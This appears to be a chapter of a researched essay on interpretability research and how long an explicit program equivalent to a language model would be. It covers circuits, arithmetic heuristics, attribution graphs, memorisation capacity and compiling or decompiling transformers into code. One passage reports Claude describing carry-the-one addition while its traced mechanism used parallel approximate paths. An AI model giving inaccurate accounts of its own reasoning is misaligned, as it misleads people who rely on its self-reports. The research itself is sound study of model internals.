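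The 26 heads keep 87% of the lead of "Mary" over "John" when every head outside the circuit is fixed at its average. But the researchers left all the MLP layers running, and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first. They also took the averages from sentences with the same structure and different names, so the fixed heads could still carry the information that a name was due. The circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why it predicts a name at all, a gap that Lee and Trott pointed out.

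Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 rules out "John" because the name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" too should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name first 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead of a second "Mary" did not have this effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

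The task is still a standard test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model gets 79.7% of such sentences right. This is well below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because they counted only whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, not above every other word.

### Subtraction by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a compact algorithm inside a larger model, because short, exact algorithms for it exist. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. They gave it prompts to complete, such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token.

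A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) are enough for nearly normal performance.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is strongly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range.

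None of these rules can subtract by itself, but several together can single out an answer. Suppose that besides the neuron for 150 to 180, another makes answers from 140 to 160 more likely, and a third makes answers ending in 8 more likely when the two numbers in the problem end in 6 and 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

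An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still answered many of these prompts correctly because other rules also contributed to the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off just 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

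Training replaced the clock network's memorised answers with a general method, but it didn't replace these rules. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and found that the rules built up gradually. The rules were already the main way the model got its answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic.

This result should be treated with caution because the matching was loose. A neuron counted as a match if its activity overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%, and the researchers chose the patterns themselves. The result also may not extend to other models. Llama can't use the digit-by-digit method that children are taught because it reads 226 as one symbol, but a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to that method.

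### Tracing one answer through Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for algorithms in larger systems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model the company was selling at the time. It uses attribution graphs, a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*.

An attribution graph describes how the model arrives at one word in one text. To make it, the researchers first train a replacement for the MLP layers. The replacement has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and it approximately reproduces what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. The researchers run the model on the text with the original layers and with the replacement. Wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an unexplained "error". They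 also copy the attention weights from the original model without explaining them.

The graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for each effect of one feature on another. The researchers delete the weak nodes and edges. They then group and label the remaining features by reading texts in which those features are active. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude, they test it by changing the same features in Claude.

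For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". It also has a shortcut that skips "Texas". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California's, Claude answered "Sacramento".

When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

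These features look much like the rules in Llama3-8B, but the researchers found that Claude uses some of them very widely. For example, the feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in a scientific citation, where a journal founded around 1960 has reached volume 36 and Claude has to predict the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Such a feature resembles a subroutine, which is a piece of code that many parts of a program can use.

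When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for the sum showed the two parallel paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to write explanations by imitating the ones in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. So a researcher can't get the explicit program by asking the model, just as a linguist can't get the rules of English by asking a speaker.

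Some of the structure resembles the way a writer plans a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude started the second line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated features for an unrelated word at that point, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time, usually in a sentence that fit it. They found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

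In this example, next-token prediction had produced a way to choose where a sentence should end and then write towards that point, which hand-written grammars lack. Nobody designed this mechanism, but a hand-written program would need something like it to write verse.

The researchers also compared requests for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, largely the same features were active for the operation "opposite" and for the word "small", and separate features were active for the language. The researchers could change the operation, the word or the language and get an appropriate answer, like changing an argument of a function. But one important step, from "opposite" to "large", worked by changing which positions the attention heads attended to, which an attribution graph can't show.

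Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

### Words the model could say

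*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), from another Anthropic team, describes a simpler way to read activations. The team measured how a small change in the activations at each layer affects the score of every word the model might write, next or later, and averaged these effects over a thousand texts. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, turns any set of activations into a ranked list of the words those activations tend to lead to.

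In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words read from its layers changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then to "seven", although Claude wrote none of them. In another test, they asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. Claude was about to answer "Soccer", but when the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

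These directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To find out how much that part matters, the researchers split the activations for various concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the part that the lens can read put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

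But when Gurnee and colleagues completely suppressed the readable part, the model could still write fluently and parse its input. It mainly lost the ability to do more complex reasoning. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to write a program for English, because the words easiest to read out of the model seem to have little to do with its grammar.

In a further test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and it correctly continued with "unacceptable". The word "adjective" was absent from the lens's readout and appeared only when Claude was asked which part of speech would come next. Claude evidently represented the grammatical category in both cases, since it used the category in both, but in the first case the representation was not in a form the lens could show.

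The lens also works only for concepts that can be written as a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's own models.

### A few algorithms and very many rules

Training seems to produce a program that combines some compact algorithms with very many narrow rules. The compact algorithms matter because the network reuses them. Induction heads continue repeated phrases and also help GPT-2 avoid predicting "John", and Claude adds final digits the same way in sums and citations. Much of the rest seems to consist of narrow rules, like the neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180.

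The published cases probably make networks look tidier than they are. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple algorithm could solve it, and Nanda's network was trained only on addition. Networks mix general and idiosyncratic rules, as hand-written grammars do, but a network's rules are harder to separate because each one only raises or lowers some scores and several usually act at once.

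For arithmetic, a programmer can ignore the 3,200 neurons and write a − b, which is shorter and always right, though it would not explain Llama's mistakes. Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for English, so a program that writes English well may need many narrow rules too.

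## How long an explicit program would have to be

Nobody can write GPT-3 as ordinary code. People may not know the algorithm, or it may be too long to write down even for someone who knew it. The amount of information in GPT-3's weights gives a rough idea of the algorithm's length.

### How much a weight can store

A file of 175 billion numbers can be much larger than the information in it requires. To measure how much information networks store, researchers train them on made-up data that contains an exactly known number of bits of information.

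In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks similar to GPT-2 on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a working city. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The birth city, university, major and employer take another 31 bits. The working city takes none, because it follows from the employer. Apart from names and pronouns, each person therefore adds about 47 bits that don't follow from anything else.

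Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately each network reproduced the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it had to be storing. Networks of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce the 2-bit figure, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

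In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used strings of 64 random tokens instead of English text. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them.

The team measured how much the network had stored by subtracting the bits needed to encode the strings using the trained network from the bits needed without it. As they added strings, this amount rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a network with 6.9 million weights. Across networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

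The number of bits stored per weight varies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test on random data with another family of transformers, which stored only 0.78 bits per weight.

### A billion lines of code

At 2 bits per weight, GPT-3 could store 350 billion bits, or about 44 gigabytes. If a line of code has 40 characters and each character takes one byte, that is 1.1 billion lines. The other two measurements give different lengths:

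| Bits per weight | Storage in GPT-3 | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 17 gigabytes | 430 million |
| 2 | 44 gigabytes | 1.1 billion |
| 3.6 | 79 gigabytes | 2.0 billion |

By the middle estimate, the program would be about 25 times as long as the Linux kernel, which passed 43 million lines in 2026 (Linux Pro Magazine, *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, 2026). At the rate people added rules to Cyc, about 12,500 per person-year, writing the program would take nearly 90,000 person-years.

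Readable code would be longer, because these estimates assume that every character carries 8 bits, as in a tightly compressed file. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about 1 bit per character. If code carried the same amount, 350 billion bits would take almost 9 billion lines.

However, these figures describe how much GPT-3 could store, and an explicit program might need much less. Allen-Zhu and Li filled their networks by repeating each fact many times, while GPT-3's training text mentions many facts only once or twice. The researchers' networks also stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven-eighths of the training tokens were filler, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

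Much of what a language model learns has a shorter description, unlike a random string. Llama3-8B uses thousands of neurons for subtraction, which a programmer can write as a − b. Later models also do more with fewer weights. Chinchilla beat GPT-3 with 70 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a continuing rise in the ability that developers get from each weight. So 175 billion weights was not the minimum for GPT-3's English.

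The capacity figures may also be too low. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may not find the best weights, so a network might be able to hold more than they measured.

### Facts and procedures

Whether a billion lines would make a language model too complex to understand depends on what the lines contain. Leemhuis notes in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of Linux consists of drivers, the code for particular devices. A programmer can study how Linux allocates memory without reading the driver for every network card.

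An explicit program could also store facts separately in a database, with one row giving Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw. A person could check or correct that row without reading any other. So a 44-gigabyte database, which would fit on a phone, can still be readable.

A better method can shorten a program's procedures, such as the one for parsing a sentence, but it can't do much to reduce the space needed to store facts. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits, and no amount of reasoning will produce it.

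Li tested this distinction with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. He compared 100 open models with known release dates, adjusting for their size. If factual recall had improved as fast as general ability, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. So developers seem to have found shorter procedures, but no way to store more facts in a model of the same size.

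Nobody has sorted GPT-3's weights into facts and procedures, so the share of each is unknown. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 4% of the 350 billion bits that GPT-3 could store. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that those facts alone wouldn't fill GPT-3.

Even with a complete database of facts, a program would still have to choose which one to use. "Marie Curie was born in" could continue with "Warsaw", "Poland" or "1867". All three are in the database, but the right choice depends on what came earlier in the text and what sort of text it is. Storing the facts separately makes the rest of the program shorter, but programmers would still have to work out how to write it.

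### How small the fluent part is

Eldan and Li (*TinyStories*, 2023) tried to find out how many weights a model needs to write English when it has few facts to learn. Models with about 125 million weights, trained on ordinary text, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that learning a huge variety of facts left these models too little capacity to learn the language.

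"TinyStories" trained small transformers on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. To vary the stories, each prompt asked for one that used a noun, a verb and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words.

Models with fewer than 10 million weights wrote fluent, mostly consistent stories several paragraphs long. Given "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went", a model with 2.5 million weights continued with "to bed", while the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, continued with "outside".

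To score the models, Eldan and Li asked GPT-4 to mark their stories out of 10, as a teacher would. In this table, width is the number of values in the residual stream at each token:

| Model | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Story model, width 64, 12 layers | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Story model, width 256, 12 layers | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Story model, width 768, 8 layers | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 6.4 | 6.0 |
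| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The narrowest model matched a large GPT-2 on grammar but did worse on consistency. In one test story, a girl called Lucy is stuck at the top of a wall after her ladder falls, and a park ranger calls out to her. A model with 1 million weights continued the story in good English, but in its version Lucy offers to help and the two go to the park to have fun, without her ever getting down from the wall.

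GPT-4 isn't an ideal judge, since it wrote some of the training stories. The comparison with GPT-2 is also a little unfair, because GPT-2 was trained on a much wider range of subjects. But the exact scores don't affect the main result, which is that a few million weights are enough for fluent English about a narrow range of subjects.

Newer models may need even fewer weights. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, noticed that 59% of the stories in the TinyStories collection contain "once upon a time". They made a more varied collection and trained models with 1.25 million to 35 million weights on it. They say their work lowers the smallest known size for a model that writes grammatical text.

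Some of the gain came from the researchers' choice of vocabulary rather than from training. They gave their models 4,096 tokens, including common English prefixes and endings such as "un" and "ing". A model with this vocabulary scored 27 points higher on coherence, out of 100, than one of the same design with GPT-2's much larger vocabulary. The researchers also warn that the weight counts in the earlier models' names leave out the token tables. TinyStories-33M, for example, has 68 million weights.

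At 2 bits per weight, a model with 1.25 million weights could store 2.5 million bits. That is about 7,800 lines of code if the code has no redundancy, or 62,500 lines if it is as redundant as English. Even a model with 10 million weights could store only 500,000 lines of such redundant code, which is about a hundredth of the length of Linux and short enough for a small team to write.

Yet nobody has hand-written a program that can continue any simple story as well as these small models do. Length can't be the obstacle at this scale, so the obstacle must be that people don't know what to write. Both problems may apply to GPT-3, but a programmer who can't write the short program couldn't write the long one either.

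### Looking up the next word

A program could get around this ignorance by looking up what usually comes next. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how closely such lookup rules match a transformer's predictions.

Each of his rules takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then finds every place in the training text that fits this pattern and counts which tokens came next. For a sentence ending in "Roxy loved to", one rule matches a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to". In the training stories, the most common next word after this pattern is "play", which the transformer also predicted.

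There are 378 rules of this kind. For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule and the transformer had the same top prediction 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

These figures overstate what simple rules can do on their own, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, which a program writing by itself would not have. When he instead used a fixed method, which always takes the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text, the share of matches fell to 57% on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia.

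With enough rules to choose from, one will match the transformer's prediction by luck. For example, if each word in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, the best rule would match every time but explain nothing. Nguyen therefore also compared the full lists of probabilities, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance from the transformer's probabilities was 0.27 for the best rule and 0.47 for the fixed method. The best rules capture some of the transformer's behavior, but their predictions still differ considerably from the transformer's.

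Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations, because an explanation would have to predict which rule applies and why. For "John wants his bank to cash the", a rule that keeps "cash the" will probably favour "check", while a rule that keeps only "the" will favour whatever is common after "the". Most of the difficulty is in deciding that "cash" matters here and "John" doesn't, and in a transformer the attention heads do much of this selection. A programmer could write the 378 rules in a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to write the code that chooses between them.

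The rules also have the weaknesses of older n-gram models. They can't use anything more than seven tokens back, and a rule for one phrase doesn't help with similar ones. They also can't pick up a new name from the story, whereas an induction head can.

A lookup table wouldn't save space either. The TinyStories text has 480 million tokens, so a table of all its sequences of up to eight tokens could have as many as 3.8 billion rows. The transformer that Nguyen compared it with has 160 million weights.

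Nguyen suggests that rules about categories of words might do better than rules about particular tokens. But he says finding a correct and compact set of them would be hard, if it is possible at all.

### The shortest program is not the clearest

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = the smallest length of p, over all programs p that output x

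A million digits that repeat "01" have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on x.

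No program can calculate this number for every x, so there is no general method we could apply to GPT-3 to find how long an explicit version would have to be. If such a program existed, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. But that string would then be the output of a short program, so its complexity couldn't be above a billion bits. Researchers can prove that a short description exists by finding one, but they generally can't prove that there is no shorter one.

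One complete description of GPT-3's weights is the training code, the training text and the random numbers used in training. Anyone who ran the code on these inputs with the same arithmetic would get exactly the same weights. The code is short, but the 300 billion tokens of text would take about 600 gigabytes at 16 bits each, compared with 350 gigabytes for the weights, also at 16 bits each.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, has a much shorter description of this kind. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that it learned from no human games. The rules and the learning method are both simple to describe, and together they produce a large network that plays better than any person. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network therefore contains very little information. But someone who reads the rules of chess and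 the training code won't learn from them why AlphaZero made a particular move.

Kolmogorov complexity misses this because it doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that does. From the models that run within a fixed amount of computation, they choose the one that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded using it. Epiplexity is the length of that model.

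A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to plot the loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. Early in training, the model predicts tokens less accurately than the finished model would, so its loss is higher. This extra loss, added up over all the tokens, is roughly the information that training put into the weights.

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a crude version of this estimate for GPT-3. Its term for training text puts the area between the loss curve and its final level, after 300 billion tokens, at about 33 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. That is about a tenth of GPT-3's capacity at 2 bits per weight, and corresponds to 100 million dense lines of code. The true figure could be very different, because the formula was fitted to the final losses of many separate models rather than to one model's loss during training.

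Even a program of exactly that length might be impossible to read. Programmers make code readable with descriptive names, comments and some repetition, all of which make it longer. If you compressed the files of the English Resource Grammar, you would get a shorter description of the same grammar, but even Flickinger couldn't read it.

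## Turning weights into readable programs

If people understand how part of a network works, they should be able to set its weights by hand. One team did this in 2021 for a small part of a network that recognises images. Other researchers have since designed a programming language for transformers and found several ways to turn trained weights into code. The best results come from small networks trained on a single task, such as sorting. In language models, code has so far replaced only one part of the calculation in some attention heads.

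### Setting weights by hand

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, has ten neurons that respond to curved edges, each at a different angle. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the earlier layers build up to these curves in stages. Neurons near the input detect short edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights for the smaller pieces that lie along its shape. A detector for the top of an arch, for example, would have positive weights for level lines in the middle and sloping lines at the sides.

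Olah, one of the team, then used this understanding to write a short Python program that filled in the weights of a new network. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the work in his newsletter, notes that Olah did this without looking at the circuit's roughly 50,000 original weights. The team showed both networks drawings of curves with different angles and radii, and the hand-set neurons responded much like the trained ones.

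This is good evidence that the team understood the circuit, since a wrong account probably wouldn't have produced working curve detectors. However, the hand-set version handled colours and textures less well. The comparison also used drawn curves, so it doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would recognise photographs with the hand-set neurons in place. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found further curve detectors, besides the ten neurons, that are not visible in single neurons.

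Setting the curve circuit's 50,000 weights by hand was feasible because many of its neurons are rotated copies of each other, so someone who understands the detector for one angle understands the others too. Shah estimates that this reduces how much someone has to understand by a factor of about 50. He wonders what the equivalent would be in language, and there is no obvious answer. Knowing why "Kim arrived Tuesday" is good English doesn't explain "a law that ...". GPT-3 also has 3.5 million times as many weights as the curve circuit.

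### A programming language for transformers

Writing weights directly is like writing a program in binary, and programmers prefer to use a programming language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one for transformers called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so a person can write a RASP program and work out which layers and attention heads would run it.

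Every RASP program starts with two lists, the tokens of the text and their positions. Some operations change each item in a list separately, as an MLP layer does. If the tokens are the letters of "hello", the positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and multiplying them by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

Two operations, called select and aggregate, do the work of an attention head. The select operation compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that pass a test, and aggregate averages the values at the marked positions. A further operation, selector_width, counts the marked positions instead. This program uses it to find how often each letter occurs:

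```
same_letter = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same_letter)
```

For "hello", the first line produces a grid with one row for each letter, and the second line counts the marks in each row:

| Letter | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
| e | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| l | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| l | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| o | | | | | ✓ | 1 |

The program returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. In Python, a programmer would probably loop through the word and keep a running tally. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the text, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can repeat a step only a limited number of times.

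Counting is less direct for a transformer than the program suggests. An attention head can only average, because its shares of attention always sum to one, but the model can compute a count from an average. Suppose the text begins with a start marker, and each "l" attends equally to the marker and to both l's. If the marker has the value 1 and every letter has the value 0, the average is 1/3. An MLP layer can take the reciprocal and subtract 1, which gives 2, the number of l's. The two-line program therefore needs one attention layer and one MLP layer.

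Weiss and colleagues also wrote a longer program that finds, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. They trained a two-layer transformer on this task, rewarding it for correct answers and for attending to the same positions as the RASP program, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. This confirms that a transformer can run the program, but not that ordinary training would find it, because the researchers supplied the attention patterns. They report that transformers trained only on the answers occasionally find the RASP solution.

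*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Researchers already know which program a compiled network runs, so they can use it to test methods for reading weights. Several groups have tried to recover the RASP programs from Tracr's networks. Trained networks are probably harder to read, because nothing in training requires variables to be kept apart.

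Tracr's developers think it unlikely that anyone will compile a full language model with Tracr. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP either, because a person can only write a program for a task whose solution they know. For English, someone would first have to extract the program from a trained network.

### Networks that convert to Python

One way to make that easier is to restrict training to programs that people can read. The weight-sparse models described earlier apply this idea loosely. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) takes it much further, restricting a transformer so tightly that a fixed procedure can convert it into Python.

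In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its result to the same list of numbers, where variables can overlap. In a Transformer Program, each attention head writes its result to its own slot. The head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A table pairs each possible query with one key, such as "position 5 looks for position 4". The head then copies the value from exactly one position, which is the nearest match or, if nothing matches, the start of the text. Each MLP layer is a lookup table, with two inputs in most of the experiments.

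Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing rules like these, so Friedman and colleagues gave every option an adjustable probability and let the network use a random blend of the options during training. They gradually shifted the blend until it was close to a single option. After training, they kept the most probable option for each choice and converted the network into a Python program that behaves identically.

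In a first test, the network read a sequence of alternating letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a", and had to give the number that had followed the last letter earlier in the sequence, which here is 1. The resulting program was an induction head written in Python, and it was right on every new example.

The researchers then tried seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to demonstrate RASP. On five of them, including reversing, sorting and checking brackets, the best program was more than 99% accurate. On the hardest, listing tokens in order of frequency, the best program was 76% accurate. The inputs were short, with at most 8 tokens for most tasks and 16 for the bracket tasks. The programs were less accurate with longer inputs and more symbols, and in the most difficult setting they fell more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers.

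One of the sorting programs is about 300 lines long. In it, an attention head looks for a 1 when the program fills early positions and for a 4 when it fills most of the later ones. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to put 1 in the first or second place. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a Python programmer would call the built-in function "sorted", and the RASP solution needs only two layers with one head. The 300 lines also leave out the final step, which uses a table of learned weights to turn the results of these rules into an answer.

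The conversion worked, but the code is still hard to understand as a whole. A reader can follow every line of the sorting program without seeing why the lines together sort a list. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem, because for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that gradient descent failed to find.

*Learning Transformer Programs* also tests the method on real English, which few projects of this kind have done. The task was to label the names of people, places and organisations in sentences from Reuters news articles. Scores were out of 100 and combined the share of labels that were correct with the share of names found. The Transformer Program scored 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that always gives a word its most common label. Both networks were small and learned from only about 14,000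 sentences, so these results don't show how the method compares with the best systems.

The Python code shows how the program distinguishes a place from an organisation. The network had sorted its 10,000 words into groups, and one rule makes "place" more likely if the previous word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In". A linguist might have written that rule, but the group also contains "Saturday" and "match", which a linguist would have put elsewhere. Labelling the names in an article is also much easier than writing the article, since the program only has to choose among a few labels for each word.

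### Python from small recurrent networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) put no such limits on the network and converted it entirely after training. They used recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads one item at a time and stores its memory in a short list of numbers called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, depends on the hidden state taking only a limited set of values.

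When they trained a network to add binary numbers and plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, the points formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two yes-or-no values, which in this case were the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS listed which cluster followed which for every input, then searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced the list. With c and d as the next digits of the two numbers, it found:

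```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The symbol "^" gives 1 when an odd number of the digits are 1. If c and d are both 1 and nothing was carried in, the program writes 0 and carries 1. This is the standard method for adding binary numbers, which the network had learned from examples. The researchers also proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not have shown.

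The clusters can represent whole numbers too. Suppose they lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the clusters as 1, 2, 4 and 5 and look for a formula that uses those numbers.

Converting a network to Python doesn't guarantee readable code. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, one version of the code has lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190" and "next_d = -b+e-x+472". It gives the right answers, but few people would guess what it does. Many different weights compute the same function, and training happened to produce messy ones. MIPS can replace the weights with simpler equivalent ones before it extracts the code. The resulting program keeps the last five numbers in five variables and returns a + b + c + d + e.

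MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given a short example of each task and three attempts at writing the code, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers left out any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS succeeded on about half of the tasks that the networks had already learned.

Some of the failures were on tasks that look easy, such as finding the largest number so far or checking whether brackets balance. In some cases, the hidden states were too noisy for MIPS to recover every value correctly. In others, the network stored a quantity that varied continuously instead of falling into clusters, as when the task was to report which number had occurred most often. A network that handles English presumably stores many continuous quantities, since words can be more or less formal and interpretations more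 or less likely.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first general method for recovering a short program from a transformer with standard training. The method works on small transformers with the same design as GPT-2. It first rewrites the network as an enormous program that does the same thing, then deletes as much of it as possible.

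The rewriting requires an assumption about layer normalisation, a step in which GPT-2 rescales the running list before each attention and MLP layer. The amount of rescaling depends on the whole list, which makes it difficult to separate what each earlier layer contributed. Huang and colleagues assume that rescaling by a fixed amount instead would make almost no difference. They prove that if it makes no difference at all, a program in D-RASP, their version of RASP, can reproduce the transformer exactly.

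D-RASP keeps each contribution to the running list in a separate variable, which records where the information started and which attention heads it passed through. Most variables are expressed in terms of tokens or positions, so a reader might see that a variable is 60% "a" and 40% "b" instead of the transformer's list of unlabelled numbers.

Keeping everything apart makes the program enormous. For one task, Huang and colleagues trained a model with four layers of four heads, and its D-RASP translation has 16,201,616 lines. The program starts with two variables, for tokens and positions. The heads in a layer make four new versions of each variable, which gives five times as many, and the MLP layer, split into a separate function for each variable, doubles that. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables that could act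 as query and key:

4 × (2² + 20² + 200² + 2,000²) = 16,161,616

The remaining 40,000 lines do everything else. At this rate, a fifth layer would bring the total to about 1.6 billion lines. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads.

Nearly all of these lines are unnecessary. A pruning program removes groups of lines while checking that the predictions stay close to the model's. It then tries to replace each remaining matrix with a named rule, such as "the key equals the query". Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. The two agree on an input only if they match on every prediction the model was trained to make on it.

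The model in the example had learned to find the most common symbol in a text. Pruning reduced its translation from 16 million lines to 3. A one-layer model trained on the same task had a 56-line translation and ended up with an equivalent 3-line program. The program averages all the tokens to get each symbol's share, and uses these shares directly as the scores for the answer.

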